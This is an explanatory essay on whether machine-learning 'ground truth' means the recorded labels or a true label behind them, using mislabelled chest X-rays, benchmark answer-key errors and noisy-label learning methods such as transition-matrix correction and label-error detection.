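# Whether ground truth in machine learning is more than the training labels

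## Labels, targets and what "ground truth" means

In machine learning, "ground truth" is the usual name for the answers that people use to train and test a system. A machine learning program learns its behaviour from examples rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. In supervised learning, the best-known form, each example comes with an answer, called a *label*, such as the word "spam" on an email, the name of a bird on a photograph or a diagnosis on an X-ray. Labels come from people, instruments and other programs, all of which make mistakes. Practitioners know this and still call the labels ground truth, but it is less clear what they mean by it. The phrase could be a loose name for whatever labels the dataset contains, or it could refer to something that the labels are meant to record and may record wrongly.

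### From the ground to the dataset

Woodhouse (2021) reports in *On 'ground' truth and why we should abandon the term* that the Oxford English Dictionary's oldest example of "ground truth" is from a poem of 1833. In the poem it means a fundamental truth, perhaps after the German *Grundwahrheit*. The term's connection with measurement seems to come from military reconnaissance. It appears in CIA documents from the first weeks of 1964, and a footnote in one of them explains it as determining the actual state of the ground in support of airborne sensors. This involved much more than a single reading, as another of the documents lists hourly weather reports for the day before the flight, flash photographs of the targets and airport logs. By 1965 the term was also used in civilian remote sensing, the study of the Earth from aircraft and satellites. If a sensor overhead registers a patch of colour,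 for example, someone can establish what it is by walking into the field and finding wheat.

Roger Hoffer wrote in a 1972 NASA report that the term "ground truth" had fallen into disfavour, partly because mistakes in collecting the data had sometimes made the "ground truth" false. Hoffer preferred "surface observations". Woodhouse's objection draws on measurement theory, where the trueness of a method is its freedom from bias relative to the true value. Often nobody knows the exact true value, so people compare against an "accepted reference value", typically the result of a method they trust more. Woodhouse considers "ground truth" a colloquial name for that reference value.

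The phrase spread all the same, and its meaning changed. Woodhouse counted about 6,088 remote-sensing articles since 1965 with the term in the title, abstract or keywords, and 22,302 in computer science and engineering. Geographers call data ground truth because someone observed it on the spot. Gil-Fournier and Parikka point out in *Ground truth to fake geographies* (2020) that the source no longer matters in machine learning, where ground truth is the set of expected outputs that developers supply for training and testing, however they obtained them.

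Current definitions of ground truth differ in how strongly they imply that the data are true. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, describe the common usage, in which a ground truth is a dataset that people view as containing the true values of some concept (they themselves argue that people construct every such dataset). Kang (2023), in *Ground Truth Tracings (GTT)*, more cautiously defines it as "what is assumed to be true by the system". The official definition, in ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), implies the least. It defines ground truth as the "value of the target variable for a particular item of labelled input data", where the target variable is whatever the system is supposed to predict. According to a note attached to the definition, the term does not imply that the labelled data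 consistently match the real-world value.

### How supervised learning uses labels

For example, developers building a system to detect pneumonia, a lung infection, in chest X-rays start with a collection of n films. Each film is an *input*, X, stored as a grid of brightness values. Its *recorded label*, Ỹ, is its label in the dataset, 1 for pneumonia and 0 for none. Its *true label*, Y, is the label it would have if no labelling error had occurred. The recorded label is also called the noisy or observed label, and the true label is also called the clean label.

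A *model* f is a function that turns an input into a predicted label, and it has adjustable numbers inside it, often millions of them. To adjust them the developers need a measure of failure. A *loss function* ℓ supplies one by comparing a prediction with a label. The simplest is the zero-one loss, which is 1 when the two differ and 0 when they agree. The average loss over the training data is the *empirical risk*:

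R̂(f) = (1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ(f(Xᵢ), Ỹᵢ), with i running from 1 to n.

*Empirical risk minimisation* means choosing, from the models under consideration, the one for which this number is lowest. In practice, developers of neural networks replace the zero-one loss with a smoother one such as cross-entropy, because they can use a smooth loss to calculate which direction to adjust each of the model's parameters. Cross-entropy also penalises a confident wrong answer more than a hesitant one.

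A low empirical risk can mean very little. If the class of models is flexible enough, some model in it will fit every training label exactly, and that includes labels that make no sense. What the developers care about is the *expected risk*, the average loss on a fresh example. Müller, Luo and Barber (2025), in *Are all models wrong?*, give the standard form. With P for the unknown probability distribution from which the examples come, and with the recorded label in the label's place,

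R_P(f) = E_P[ℓ(f(X), Ỹ)],

where E_P stands for the average over P. Nobody can compute this, since nobody knows P. But the developers can set some labelled films aside before training and measure the average loss on those. This is the *held-out test set*. Its films had no influence on the choice of model, so if they come independently from the same P, their average loss is an unbiased estimate of the expected risk. With the zero-one loss, one minus that average is the model's test accuracy.

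Both formulas use Ỹ because those are the labels recorded in the file. If Y replaces Ỹ, the expected risk becomes a different quantity, which the test set estimates only to the extent that Y and Ỹ agree.

The gap between recorded and true labels can change which answer is best. Films that look alike may have different labels, so an image can determine at most a probability for each label. This is the *class posterior*, written P(Ỹ|X) for recorded labels and P(Y|X) for true ones. The *Bayes classifier* picks the most probable label for each input under a given posterior, and no other rule has a lower expected zero-one loss. Suppose that 60% of the films that look just like a certain one have the true label "pneumonia", and that the labelling misses a third of these and adds no false ones. Then 40% have the recorded label "pneumonia". The Bayes classifier therefore predicts "pneumonia" for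 true labels but "no pneumonia" for recorded labels, and collecting more data of the same kind will not remove this disagreement.

### An X-ray filed as "pneumonia"

MIMIC-CXR is a public collection of 377,110 chest radiographs from a hospital in Boston. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, reproduce the radiology report for an X-ray that the dataset labels "pneumonia". The patient had a history of Hodgkin's lymphoma and a new fever, and the X-ray was taken to check for pneumonia. The radiologist found the lungs well aerated and concluded: "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia." (Consolidation is lung tissue that has filled with fluid or other material, a typical sign of the disease.)

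So the recorded label is "pneumonia" and the true label, which careful readers of the report would have recorded, is "no pneumonia". The discrepancy arose in the *labelling process*, meaning the people, instruments, instructions and rules that turn an example into a recorded label. Here the last step was a program. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) introduced it for a Stanford dataset of 224,316 radiographs, and the makers of MIMIC-CXR used it too. The program searches a report for phrases that match 14 observations, uses rules about wording and grammar to classify each mention as positive, negative or uncertain, and combines the results. A mention that matches no rule counts as positive, so a radiograph can be labelled "pneumonia" even when its report rules pneumonia out. Irvin and colleagues tested the program on 1,000 reports that two radiologists had annotated. At detecting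 negated mentions, its F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses, where 1 is perfect) was 0.977 for collapsed lung but only 0.750 for pneumonia.

Neither label establishes whether the patient had pneumonia, which is the *target property*, the feature of the world that the label is meant to indicate. Irvin and colleagues acknowledge that pneumonia is a clinical diagnosis, and they included the label to represent images that suggested infection. An X-ray can fail to show pneumonia. In *Comparing Sensitivity of Ultrasonography and Plain Chest Radiography in Detection of Pneumonia*, all 280 patients had CT-confirmed pneumonia, and plain radiography missed 48 of them (17.1%). In *Organizational Benefits of Ultra-Low-Dose Chest CT Compared to Chest Radiography*, a retrospective comparison from an emergency department, image findings matched the findings at discharge for 68.7% of the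 patients who had an X-ray and 88% of those who had a low-dose CT. The lymphoma patient may therefore have had a pneumonia that the film did not show. In that case, the recorded label would be right about the patient by accident, and the true label would be wrong. The CT scan and the discharge findings are also reference values in Woodhouse's sense, and researchers can reach the target property only through some further measurement.

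Careful readers can also file different labels without making a mistake, depending on what they read and what they were told to do with it. Jain, Smit and colleagues (2021), in *VisualCheXbert*, took 500 studies for which five radiologists had labelled the images, by majority vote, and another radiologist had labelled the summary sections of the written reports. Agreement was poor, with an average Cohen's kappa over eight categories of between 0.31 and 0.43, depending on how one counts uncertain labels (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Some of the disagreement was error, but much of it was not. For an enlarged heart, 101 studies had a positive image label and a negative report label, partly because doctors in intensive care often leave the condition out of a report unless it has changed. For a widened central chest the number was 223, which Jain and colleagues attributed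 to the instruction that the report reader mark only the most specific condition and leave the broader one blank. Mismatches occur in both directions. In a set of 1,000 studies, *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019) lists 239 with a normal report label that conflicted with the image annotations, and 194 with an abnormal report label where image review found nothing.

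The number of pneumonia cases in a dataset also depends on how developers treat uncertain labels. In the Stanford training data, the program marked pneumonia as positive in 2.44% of studies and as uncertain in 8.34%. Counting the uncertain studies as positive more than quadruples that number without any change in the patients.

The X-rays can illustrate the technical vocabulary of mislabelling. The *noise transition matrix* T is a table in which T(i,j) is the probability that true label i ends up in the dataset as j; if one negative report in ten became "pneumonia", the entry for that pair would be 0.1. Noise is *instance-dependent* when this probability varies with the input as well as the true label, for instance if the program failed more often on films of patients with lymphoma. A quantity is *identifiable* if the distribution of observable data, together with the stated assumptions,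 fixes it uniquely. A *trusted set* is a small set of examples whose labels people take to be correct on independent grounds, such as the 500 studies with five radiologists each. *Human label variation* is disagreement between annotators that need not be error. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, stress that raters can classify the same object differently without any of them being wrong. Radiologists with different thresholds for calling a finding positive are a fair example.

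### What "accurate" refers to

The *data-generating process* is the real causal history that produced both the inputs and the recorded labels. It includes everything that led to the film and its label: the infection or its absence, the scanner, the radiologist's sentence and the program's rules. The labelling process is one part of it. Someone could interfere with these events, say by rewriting a rule in the labelling program. The *data-generating distribution*, written P in the formulas, is a mathematical model that assigns probabilities to pairs of image and label. People assume the data come from this distribution, but it contains no causes and could fit many different histories equally well.

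Suppose a company announces a pneumonia detector with 90% accuracy. If the test labels came from the same program as the training labels, the detector agreed with that program's labels 90% of the time, and it is marked wrong if it answers "no pneumonia" for the lymphoma patient, as the radiologist did. Irvin and colleagues trained on the program's labels but tested against the consensus of five radiologists looking at the images, so their scores measure agreement with that consensus. A hospital buying the detector presumably wants to know how often it is right about whether patients have pneumonia. These three measures can give very different results. *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment* (2024) describes the same difficulty in remote sensing, where analysts usually treat the reference data as perfect, although errors in them can make the apparent accuracy differ greatly from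 the real one.

Four views of ground truth differ on whether calling a system accurate is a claim about the recorded labels, the true labels, the target property, or the process that produced the data.

- The recorded labels are the ground truth, and accuracy is agreement with them.
- A true label lies behind each recorded one, and accuracy is agreement with that, whether or not anyone has written it down.
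- Ground truth is a standard that people construct for a purpose, so one task can have several, and accuracy is always relative to one of them.
- What stands behind the labels is the whole process that produced the data, labellers included, and a system is accurate to the extent that it captures that process.

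## The view that the recorded labels are the ground truth

The simplest of the four views is that the ground truth is just the labels in the file, and some introductions to machine learning define the term this way. TDWI's *What Is Ground Truth?*, written for data professionals, defines it as "the label attached to each training example". Radiopaedia, a reference site for radiologists, has a similar definition, "data assumed to be correct". The *ground truth* entry in the glossary of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Humans at the Heart of Algorithms* is slightly stricter, since it requires developers to "know the correct classification or output value" for some of the training data, which they may get from human labelling, sensors or simulation.

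Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* instead defines ground truth as "Reality. The thing that actually happened." In its example, a model predicts whether a first-year student will graduate within six years, and the ground truth is whether the student did. But it also defines loss as a measure of how far a prediction is from its label, so by Google's own account, training uses the recorded label rather than the actual outcome.

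Hardly anyone seems to hold the view strictly. TDWI goes on to warn that annotators make mistakes and that the resulting ground truth "is not perfectly reliable", which suggests that there is something beyond the labels for them to get wrong. The strict version is still worth taking seriously because the way people train and test models supports it.

### Two worlds with the same labels

A training program A takes a set of labelled examples S = {(X₁, Ỹ₁), …, (Xₙ, Ỹₙ)} and a random seed r, the number from which it generates its random choices. It returns a model f = A(S, r) without taking the true labels Y as input.

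Two possible worlds could differ only in the lungs of the lymphoma patient whose X-ray MIMIC-CXR labels "pneumonia". In one world the patient has an infection that the X-ray doesn't show, and in the other the patient has no infection. The X-ray and the recorded label are the same in both worlds, so the program returns exactly the same model. The patient's lungs can therefore affect the model only through S.

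Testing does not distinguish the worlds either, because the test score depends only on the model, the test inputs and the recorded test labels. A CT scan would not change this, since the radiologist's finding would only be a second set of labels, and predictions would still never be compared with the lung itself.

For some tasks, it is hard to see what the ground truth could be other than the recorded labels. Sam (2024), in *Supervision and truth*, describes how language models learn to predict the next word of a text (more exactly the next token, which is often a word). The label for each position is the word that actually comes next, so no annotator had to judge anything. One of TDWI's examples is similar, a spam filter whose labels record which emails users moved to the spam folder. If the filter is meant to predict what users will do with an email, the label and the target property are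 nearly the same. Sam also points out that if developers want a next word that makes the statement *true*, and not merely a likely one, the text no longer supplies the label.

The two-worlds argument is correct about training, but it does not show that the recorded labels are the ground truth. A doctor who sees the same film and the same report in both worlds will form the same belief in both. That belief is true in one world and false in the other, and no one would conclude that it was about the report. Identical evidence leads to identical models, but the model may still be right more often in one world than in the other.

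### Learning theory without a target

A branch of mathematics also supports the view. The standard theory of *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, assumes that a correct rule c from a known class has labelled every example. The learner has to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a hypothesis that disagrees with c on at most a fraction ε of new examples.

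Kearns, Schapire and Sellie (1994), in *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning*, set out to make "virtually no assumptions on the target function". They built on a framework that David Haussler had published in 1992, in which inputs and outcomes come from an arbitrary joint distribution P. Without a target, the learner needs some other standard, since nearness to the target, as they put it, "may be impossible or undefined". Their substitute is a *touchstone class* T, a set of rules for the learner to compete with. The learner succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it outputs a hypothesis h with

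R_P(h) ≤ inf R_P(t) + ε,

where the infimum (the lowest value that the rules reach or approach) runs over all t in T, and R_P is the expected risk from the previous section, with recorded labels in it. So the learner only has to do nearly as well as the best rule in T at predicting the labels, however bad that best rule is.

Empirical risk minimisation achieves this if there are enough examples. Suppose T is finite and the sample is large enough that, for every rule in T at once, the empirical risk R̂ is within ε/2 of the expected risk. Let ĥ be the rule with the lowest empirical risk and t* the one with the lowest expected risk. Then

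R_P(ĥ) ≤ R̂(ĥ) + ε/2 ≤ R̂(t*) + ε/2 ≤ R_P(t*) + ε.

The middle step holds because ĥ has the lowest empirical risk of all the rules, including t*. With k rules and losses between 0 and 1, a standard bound guarantees that n ≥ (2/ε²) · ln(2k/δ) independent examples are enough. For a thousand rules and ε = δ = 0.05, that is about 8,500 labelled films.

This derivation doesn't require the labels to be correct. It works for labels from five careful radiologists, labels from a program that misreads negations, and coin flips. With coin flips, every rule has an expected risk of one half, so the learner succeeds trivially. In the earlier example, where the labelling missed a third of the pneumonia cases among similar films, an agnostic learner with enough data and a rich enough T will answer "no pneumonia", which counts as a success under the definition above.

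So a theory of learning can be complete and useful without ever referring to true labels. It may not support the stronger claim that there are none. Kearns and colleagues chose the word "agnostic" because its root means "not known". They also distinguish the values that the process under study may output from the values that the learner observes, because the learner may have access only to something derived from the output. They make no general assumption about how the two are related.

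The conference abstract *Agnostic Learning* notes that the same definition can also be read as learning a true function from labels with arbitrary, even adversarial, noise. Kearns and colleagues had already proved part of this connection. Under a mild condition on the class of rules, an efficient agnostic learner gives an efficient PAC learner that tolerates a small rate of malicious errors in its examples, and a weaker converse also holds. People who believe in hidden true labels and people who don't can therefore use the same theorems, so the mathematics will not settle their disagreement.

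### When people correct the key

Dataset creators regularly announce that some labels are wrong and change them, which is a difficulty for this view.

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller looked for label errors in ten standard datasets of images, text and audio. A program first flagged labels by comparing each one with the class probabilities that a trained model gave for the example. Five crowd workers then looked at each flagged example (or a random sample of them, in the two largest datasets) and said whether they saw the recorded label, the model's predicted label, both or neither. If fewer than three of the five backed the recorded label, the researchers counted it as an error.

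Crowd workers confirmed an average of 51% of the errors the program had flagged, which put the average error rate across the ten datasets at 3.3% or more. The rate ranged from 0.15% for the handwritten digits of MNIST to about 10% for the sketches of QuickDraw. In ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that had long been the main test for image classifiers, 2,916 of the 50,000 validation images had a wrong label, or nearly 6%. That figure was too low, because experts who spent 67 seconds on each image, compared with the crowd workers' five, also found errors in 16% of a sample that the program had not flagged. Including those errors would bring the total to almost 20%.

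Removing the label errors hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models, but the ranking nearly reversed on the images that received a new label. NASNet-large fell from first to 29th, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models had learned to reproduce the systematic errors in the labels.

That may be so, but the correction procedure itself favored ResNet-50, the network that supplied the suggestions workers saw for ImageNet. An image counted as correctable only if a majority preferred ResNet-50's suggestion to the recorded label, so it is not surprising that ResNet-50 and a smaller version of it did well on those images. Northcutt and colleagues also admit that a "corrected" label can be wrong even when all five workers agreed on it. The workers settled on the suggested replacement for only 1,428 of the 2,916 errors.

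Tests for language models have the same problem with their answer keys. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse audited the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known set of expert-written questions, and concluded that about 30% were likely wrong. OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of an older set of programming tasks, in 2024, and reported further defects in benchmarks of this kind in 2026.

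Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, took 250 questions from four physics benchmarks on which the graders had rejected the answers of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Physics PhD students examined each case and found that the question or the reference answer was at fault in 143. In another 95, the grader had rejected a correct answer, often because it was written in a different but equivalent form, and in the other 12 the model had made a mistake.

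One of the faulty keys is a label that can be shown to be wrong without consulting a better authority. The task was to find the value of (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄) from the apparent angles between four stars, and the key gives −√2. A cosine is never greater than 1, so the numerator and denominator can't be negative, and neither can their ratio. The reviewer traced the mistake to the last line of arithmetic, which should have given 2 − √2. In another question, the task was to find an electron's time of flight, but no distance or timing data were supplied. The key gives 33 nanoseconds. The reviewer had no better label to offer, and Ansari and colleagues dropped the question.

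Their numbers call for some caution. The students looked only at rejected answers, so they would have missed a wrong key that GPT-5.6 Sol happened to match. They could also see the model's response and an AI-written preliminary review. Two students independently reviewed 196 of the questions and disagreed on 56, which a third review settled. In 22 of those 56, one student blamed the model and the other did not.

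Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) discovered errors in the answer key for *TheoPhysEval* by accident. They had collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, with answers, from specialists. Each problem would typically take a world expert about a day or less. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with web search and code execution, at first appeared to have failed several of them. Chandra and colleagues took these cases back to the specialists and found subtle errors in the original solutions. Once the specialists had corrected the errors, Astra's answer turned out to be right every time, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

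### What a correction presupposes

Between the first marking and the second, Astra's answers stayed the same and so did the physics. If accuracy is agreement with the recorded label, Astra was wrong about these problems until someone edited a file, and then it was right. That is hard to believe, and it suggests an argument against the view:

1. The specialists judged that some of their own recorded answers were wrong.
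2. An answer can be wrong only by some standard. Every label agrees with itself, so the standard was not the recorded answer.
3. The specialists' judgement was correct, or at the very least it made sense.
4. So there is a standard of correctness other than the recorded label.

A defender of the view will probably attack the second step. Astra disagreed with the old key and agrees with the new one, but both are facts about labels. On this view, calling the old key "wrong" only means that a more trusted labelling procedure gives a different result. This description fits Ansari's students and Northcutt's crowd workers well, since each group produced another set of labels with its own error rate.

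The reply is good as far as it goes, but it depends on what "more trusted" means. It can't mean "more recent", since a clerk who mistypes a diagnosis while copying a file has made the most recent label and corrected nothing. Nor can it mean "more repeatable", since the program that labelled the chest X-rays will label the lymphoma patient's film "pneumonia" every time someone runs it, whereas two radiologists may disagree. Defining it as "more expensive" or "better credentialed" doesn't seem to work either, because people pay for 67 seconds of an expert's attention in the expectation that the expert will be right more often, and "right" here can't mean "in agreement with the expert".

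Computer-checked proofs are the hardest case for the defender. A proof assistant is a program that tests each step of a formally written proof against fixed rules of inference. Its verdict is a label in the thin sense that it is a record, and it could be wrong if the program had a bug, or useless if the formal statement failed to capture the intended question. But the verdict comes with the proof, which anyone can check again with different software. The two-worlds argument also does not apply here. Two worlds can contain the same film and different lungs, but a fixed mathematical question has the same answer in every world. Likewise, the ratio of the star angles is not negative in any world, whatever answer the key records.

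A biopsy is much more like an ordinary label. The needle can miss the tumour, the pathologist can misread the slide, and somebody has to enter the result. Radiopaedia lists both pathology results and the opinions of experienced radiologists as sources of ground truth. It advises developers to find out "how true" theirs is by measuring how much observers differ from one another and how much each observer's own readings vary. The defender can accept this advice because it compares labels only with other labels. But a biopsy can reveal a tumour that the film does not show, which agreement among people reading the film can never do. Doctors trust the biopsy more because the tissue comes from the patient's body, so the result depends on the disease and not on what the film shows.

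The defender's one better option is to say that a procedure earns trust when its labels predict other labels. A biopsy result predicts the surgeon's report and the patient's response to treatment better than a reading of the film does. This explains, without mentioning truth, most of what people do when they correct a key. But the defender then gives up the claim that the ground truth is the labels in the file, because the standard is now all the records that people have made or will make. Even those records may not be enough. If nobody ever gave the lymphoma patient a CT scan, the defender must either deny that there is any fact about whether the label was right or appeal to what a scan would have shown, and no dataset contains that label.

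## The view that a true label lies behind the recorded one

Most people would say that "no pneumonia" was the correct label for the lymphoma patient's X-ray all along, and would have been even if nobody had noticed the mistake. Researchers who study *learning with noisy labels* start from this intuition. They assume that every example has a true label Y, although the dataset contains only the recorded label Ỹ, and they judge a method by how well the resulting model predicts Y. On this view, correcting an answer key means replacing labels that differ from the true ones with labels that, as far as anyone can tell, match them.

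The assumption has a weaker and a stronger form. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (2026) uses the weaker form, in which each input x has a hidden true label drawn from the class posterior P(Y|X = x), so identical inputs can have different true labels. Hu and Ma (2026), in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*, use the stronger form, in which each input has exactly one correct class and any doubt about that class comes from the labelling. The stronger form is reasonable for photographs of cats and lorries, but much less so for predictions about patients, since patients with identical measurements can have different outcomes.

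Neither form specifies what makes a label true. *A Theory of Learning with Corrupted Labels* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2018) gives the example of someone who wants to predict an expert's diagnoses from symptoms but only has data from the expert's apprentice. The expert's diagnosis is the true label Y and the apprentice's is the recorded label Ỹ, and the theorems hold even if the expert is often wrong about the patients. A label can therefore count as true just because the better labeller would have written it.

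### How labels go wrong

A *noise model* describes how Ỹ comes to differ from Y. Dana Angluin and Philip Laird studied the simplest one in 1988. They kept Valiant's assumption that a correct rule labels every example, but let each label flip with the same probability η, below one half. With K classes, the usual version is *symmetric noise*, which spreads η evenly over the K − 1 wrong classes. *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* (Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a screening test with a fixed failure rate, such as a rapid COVID test.

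If the probability of an error depends only on the true class, the noise transition matrix T describes it completely. For the labelling that misses a third of pneumonia cases and adds no false ones, T(pneumonia, none) is 1/3 and T(none, pneumonia) is 0. Most of the methods below use this model. Nagaraj and colleagues also list a version in which error rates differ between groups of people. For example, doctors in the United States misdiagnose dementia at different rates in different racial groups.

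Instance-dependent noise is the most general model. Every input has its own matrix T(x), so a faint infection can be easier to miss than an obvious one. This is surely closer to how people and programs make mistakes. It is also much harder to work with, because a dataset usually has only one label for each input, and one label is not enough to estimate a whole matrix.

### Ones filed as sevens

An image can end up with the recorded label j from any true label i. Adding up the possibilities gives

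P(Ỹ = j | x) = Σᵢ P(Ỹ = j | Y = i, x) · P(Y = i | x) = Σᵢ T(i,j) · P(Y = i | x).

The second step replaces P(Ỹ = j | Y = i, x) with T(i,j), which is correct if the noise depends only on the class. With the probabilities written as columns of numbers, the equation becomes

P(Ỹ|x) = Tᵀ P(Y|x),

where Tᵀ is T with its rows and columns exchanged. (Some papers define T the other way round and omit the exchange.)

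Suppose annotators label 20% of handwritten 1s as 7s and make no other mistakes. Then T(1,1) = 0.8, T(1,7) = 0.2, T(7,1) = 0 and T(7,7) = 1. Given an image that is certainly a 1, a model that learns to predict the recorded labels perfectly will assign probability 0.8 to "1" and 0.2 to "7". Its top choice is still correct, but with a confidence of 0.8 instead of 1.

If the annotators label 60% of the 1s as 7s, the probabilities for an image of a 1 become 0.4 for "1" and 0.6 for "7". The perfect learner then picks "7", which is wrong, and more data labeled the same way will not help.

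Someone who knows T can recover the true probability in both cases. Only true 1s ever receive the label "1", so P(Ỹ = 1|x) = T(1,1) · P(Y = 1|x). Dividing by T(1,1) gives the true probability, which is 0.8/0.8 = 1 in the first case and 0.4/0.4 = 1 in the second. The method therefore works even when most labels in a class are wrong. It fails only if T has no inverse, as when annotators label every 1 as a 7, so that the labels no longer distinguish the two digits.

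Inversion magnifies errors. If the learner's estimate of P(Ỹ = 1|x) is off by 0.05, the corrected probability is off by about 0.06 in the first case and 0.125 in the second.

### Correcting the loss

In 2013 Nagarajan Natarajan and colleagues built this idea into the loss function, so that ordinary training on the recorded labels would aim at the true ones. van Rooyen and Williamson, who generalised the method, give the formula for two classes that flip with the same probability σ. If a is the prediction and −ỹ is the opposite of the recorded label ỹ, the corrected loss is

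ℓ′(ỹ, a) = [(1 − σ) · ℓ(ỹ, a) − σ · ℓ(−ỹ, a)] / (1 − 2σ).

With the zero-one loss and σ = 0.2, a prediction that disagrees with the recorded label gets a loss of 4/3, and one that agrees gets −1/3. A prediction that matches the true label will agree with the recorded one 80% of the time, so its average loss is 0.8 · (−1/3) + 0.2 · (4/3) = 0. The average for a wrong prediction is 0.8 · (4/3) + 0.2 · (−1/3) = 1. These averages equal the zero-one losses computed from the true labels.

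Learning with the corrected loss takes more data. In van Rooyen and Williamson's bound, the uncertainty grows with the largest value the corrected loss can take. For the zero-one loss, the same guarantee takes about 1.8 times as many examples at σ = 0.2 as with correct labels, and nine times as many at σ = 0.4.

Giorgio Patrini and colleagues popularised another version for neural networks in 2017. The network outputs probabilities for the true label, the program multiplies them by Tᵀ, and training compares the product with the recorded label. In the 60% case, if the network gives "1" a probability of 1, the multiplication turns this into 0.4 for "1" and 0.6 for "7". No other prediction fits the recorded labels better, so training does not push the network towards "7".

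All of this requires T, which developers rarely have. Patrini's group estimated it from *anchor points*, inputs that belong to one class with certainty. The developer trains a model on the recorded labels, finds the image to which it gives the highest probability of "1", and assumes that this image is certainly a 1. The developer then uses the model's probabilities for that image as the row of T for true 1s. In the example they would be 0.4 and 0.6, the correct values. But the developer cannot confirm from the recorded labels that the image is an anchor point. If it had only a 90% probability of being a 1, the developer would estimate 0.36 instead of 0.4. Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Provably End-to-end Label-noise Learning without Anchor Points*, replaced this assumption with a milder one about how varied the true class posteriors are, and noted that T is not identifiable without some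 extra assumption.

The anchor method also relies on the model's probabilities for a single image, which neural networks often get wrong. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026) points out that such estimates can improve slowly as data is added. For a class posterior of ordinary smoothness and inputs with ten features, the error can shrink as slowly as n to the power −1/12, where n is the number of training examples, so halving it would take 4,096 times as much data.

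Their alternative uses many images per class. For each class, they train a program to select a group of inputs that contains at least a set fraction γ of the data and in which that recorded label is as common as possible. The frequencies of the recorded labels within the group estimate that class's row of T. The error is at most a bias, which depends on how many members of the group truly belong to other classes, plus a term that shrinks as 1/√(γn). In tests on handwritten digits and printed letters, the error of the anchor method levelled off as the data grew, while the error of the new estimators kept falling, roughly in parallel with that of a reference method that started from the true T. The approach requires a lot of computation when there are many classes and may work poorly for rare ones.

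### Losses that do without T

Developers can also choose a loss function that wrong labels affect less. A loss L is *symmetric* if, for any prediction u, its values over all K possible labels add up to the same constant C. Under symmetric noise with rate η, the average loss of u on an example with true label y is then

(1 − η) · L(u, y) + η/(K − 1) · [C − L(u, y)] = [1 − ηK/(K − 1)] · L(u, y) + a constant.

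As long as the bracket on the right is positive, the predictions that minimise the loss on true labels also minimise it on recorded ones. With ten classes, this holds for noise rates below 90%. The result doesn't require knowing η, but the true label must be the most common recorded label for its class. If annotators label 60% of the 1s as 7s, a symmetric loss favours "7" for images of 1s, as cross-entropy does.

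Cross-entropy is not symmetric, and losses that are tend to train badly. In a comparison by Hu and Ma on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, cross-entropy reached 71.4% test accuracy with no added label errors, while a symmetric version reached 29.5%. Recent work therefore looks for compromises. Hu and Ma proposed two and tested them on CIFAR-10, a similar set with ten classes. With 40% symmetric noise, accuracy fell from 90.4% to 58.1% for cross-entropy and from 91.6% to 87.6% for the better of the new losses. With 80% noise, the figures were 19.2% for cross-entropy and 64.7% for the new loss. The gap was smaller when 40% of labels were wrong in a fixed pattern between classes, with cross-entropy at 73.6% and the new loss at 81.1%. Even with a robust loss, accuracy can fall late in training as the network begins to memorise wrong labels.

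### Finding the wrong labels

A third group of methods tries to find the individual labels that are wrong. Neural networks tend to fit correct labels earlier in training than wrong ones, so these methods usually assume that a high loss suggests a wrong label. In co-teaching, from 2018, two networks train side by side, and each selects the low-loss examples in a batch for the other to learn from. DivideMix, from 2020, also trains two networks. After each pass through the data, it uses the losses to split the examples into those that are probably labelled correctly and those that are probably mislabelled. For the mislabelled group, it discards the labels but keeps the images.

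Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller flagged suspicious test labels with a technique called confident learning, which sets a threshold for each class. The threshold for "7" is the average probability of "7" that a model gives to images recorded as "7". If an image recorded as "1" gets a probability of "7" above that threshold, it counts as a probable 7 mislabeled as a 1. The program uses these counts to estimate how often each true label is recorded as each possible label, then flags a corresponding number of examples.

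These methods in effect treat the label a model would predict from the rest of the data as the true one. This is a sensible guess, but the methods predictably flag a correctly labelled picture of an unusual 1 as an error and accept mistakes that annotators make consistently.

Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, compared many detection rules. They let each rule flag as many examples as the dataset had wrong labels, and scored it by the share of wrong labels it missed. The most reliable rule was a new combination that averages the model's probabilities over all of training, then scores each example by how much the probability of the most likely other class exceeds that of the recorded class. The table compares this rule with the loss at the end of training, which is the criterion behind co-teaching, and with the best of six versions of confident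 learning.

| Dataset and type of error | Labels wrong | Missed by final loss | Missed by confident learning | Missed by averaged margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random flips | 20% | 9.0% | 9.3% | 7.2% |
| CIFAR-10, flips to one particular class | 20% | 13.3% | 16.9% | 6.1% |
| CIFAR-10N, labels combined from several people | 9% | 33.9% | 37.4% | 23.4% |
| Clothing1M, clothing photographs with real errors | 38% | 32.3% | 38.3% | 28.4% |
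| Food-101N, food photographs with real errors | 19% | 43.8% | 44.7% | 35.1% |

All three do far better than chance, which would miss about 80% of the random flips and 62% of the errors in Clothing1M. But the best method misses about a quarter to a third of the errors in the last three rows, compared with about 7% of the random flips. A likely reason is that people mislabel images that are hard to tell apart, and a model gives high probability to the same wrong labels. Differences in datasets and networks may also explain part of the gap, since only CIFAR-10N uses the same pictures as the artificial tests.

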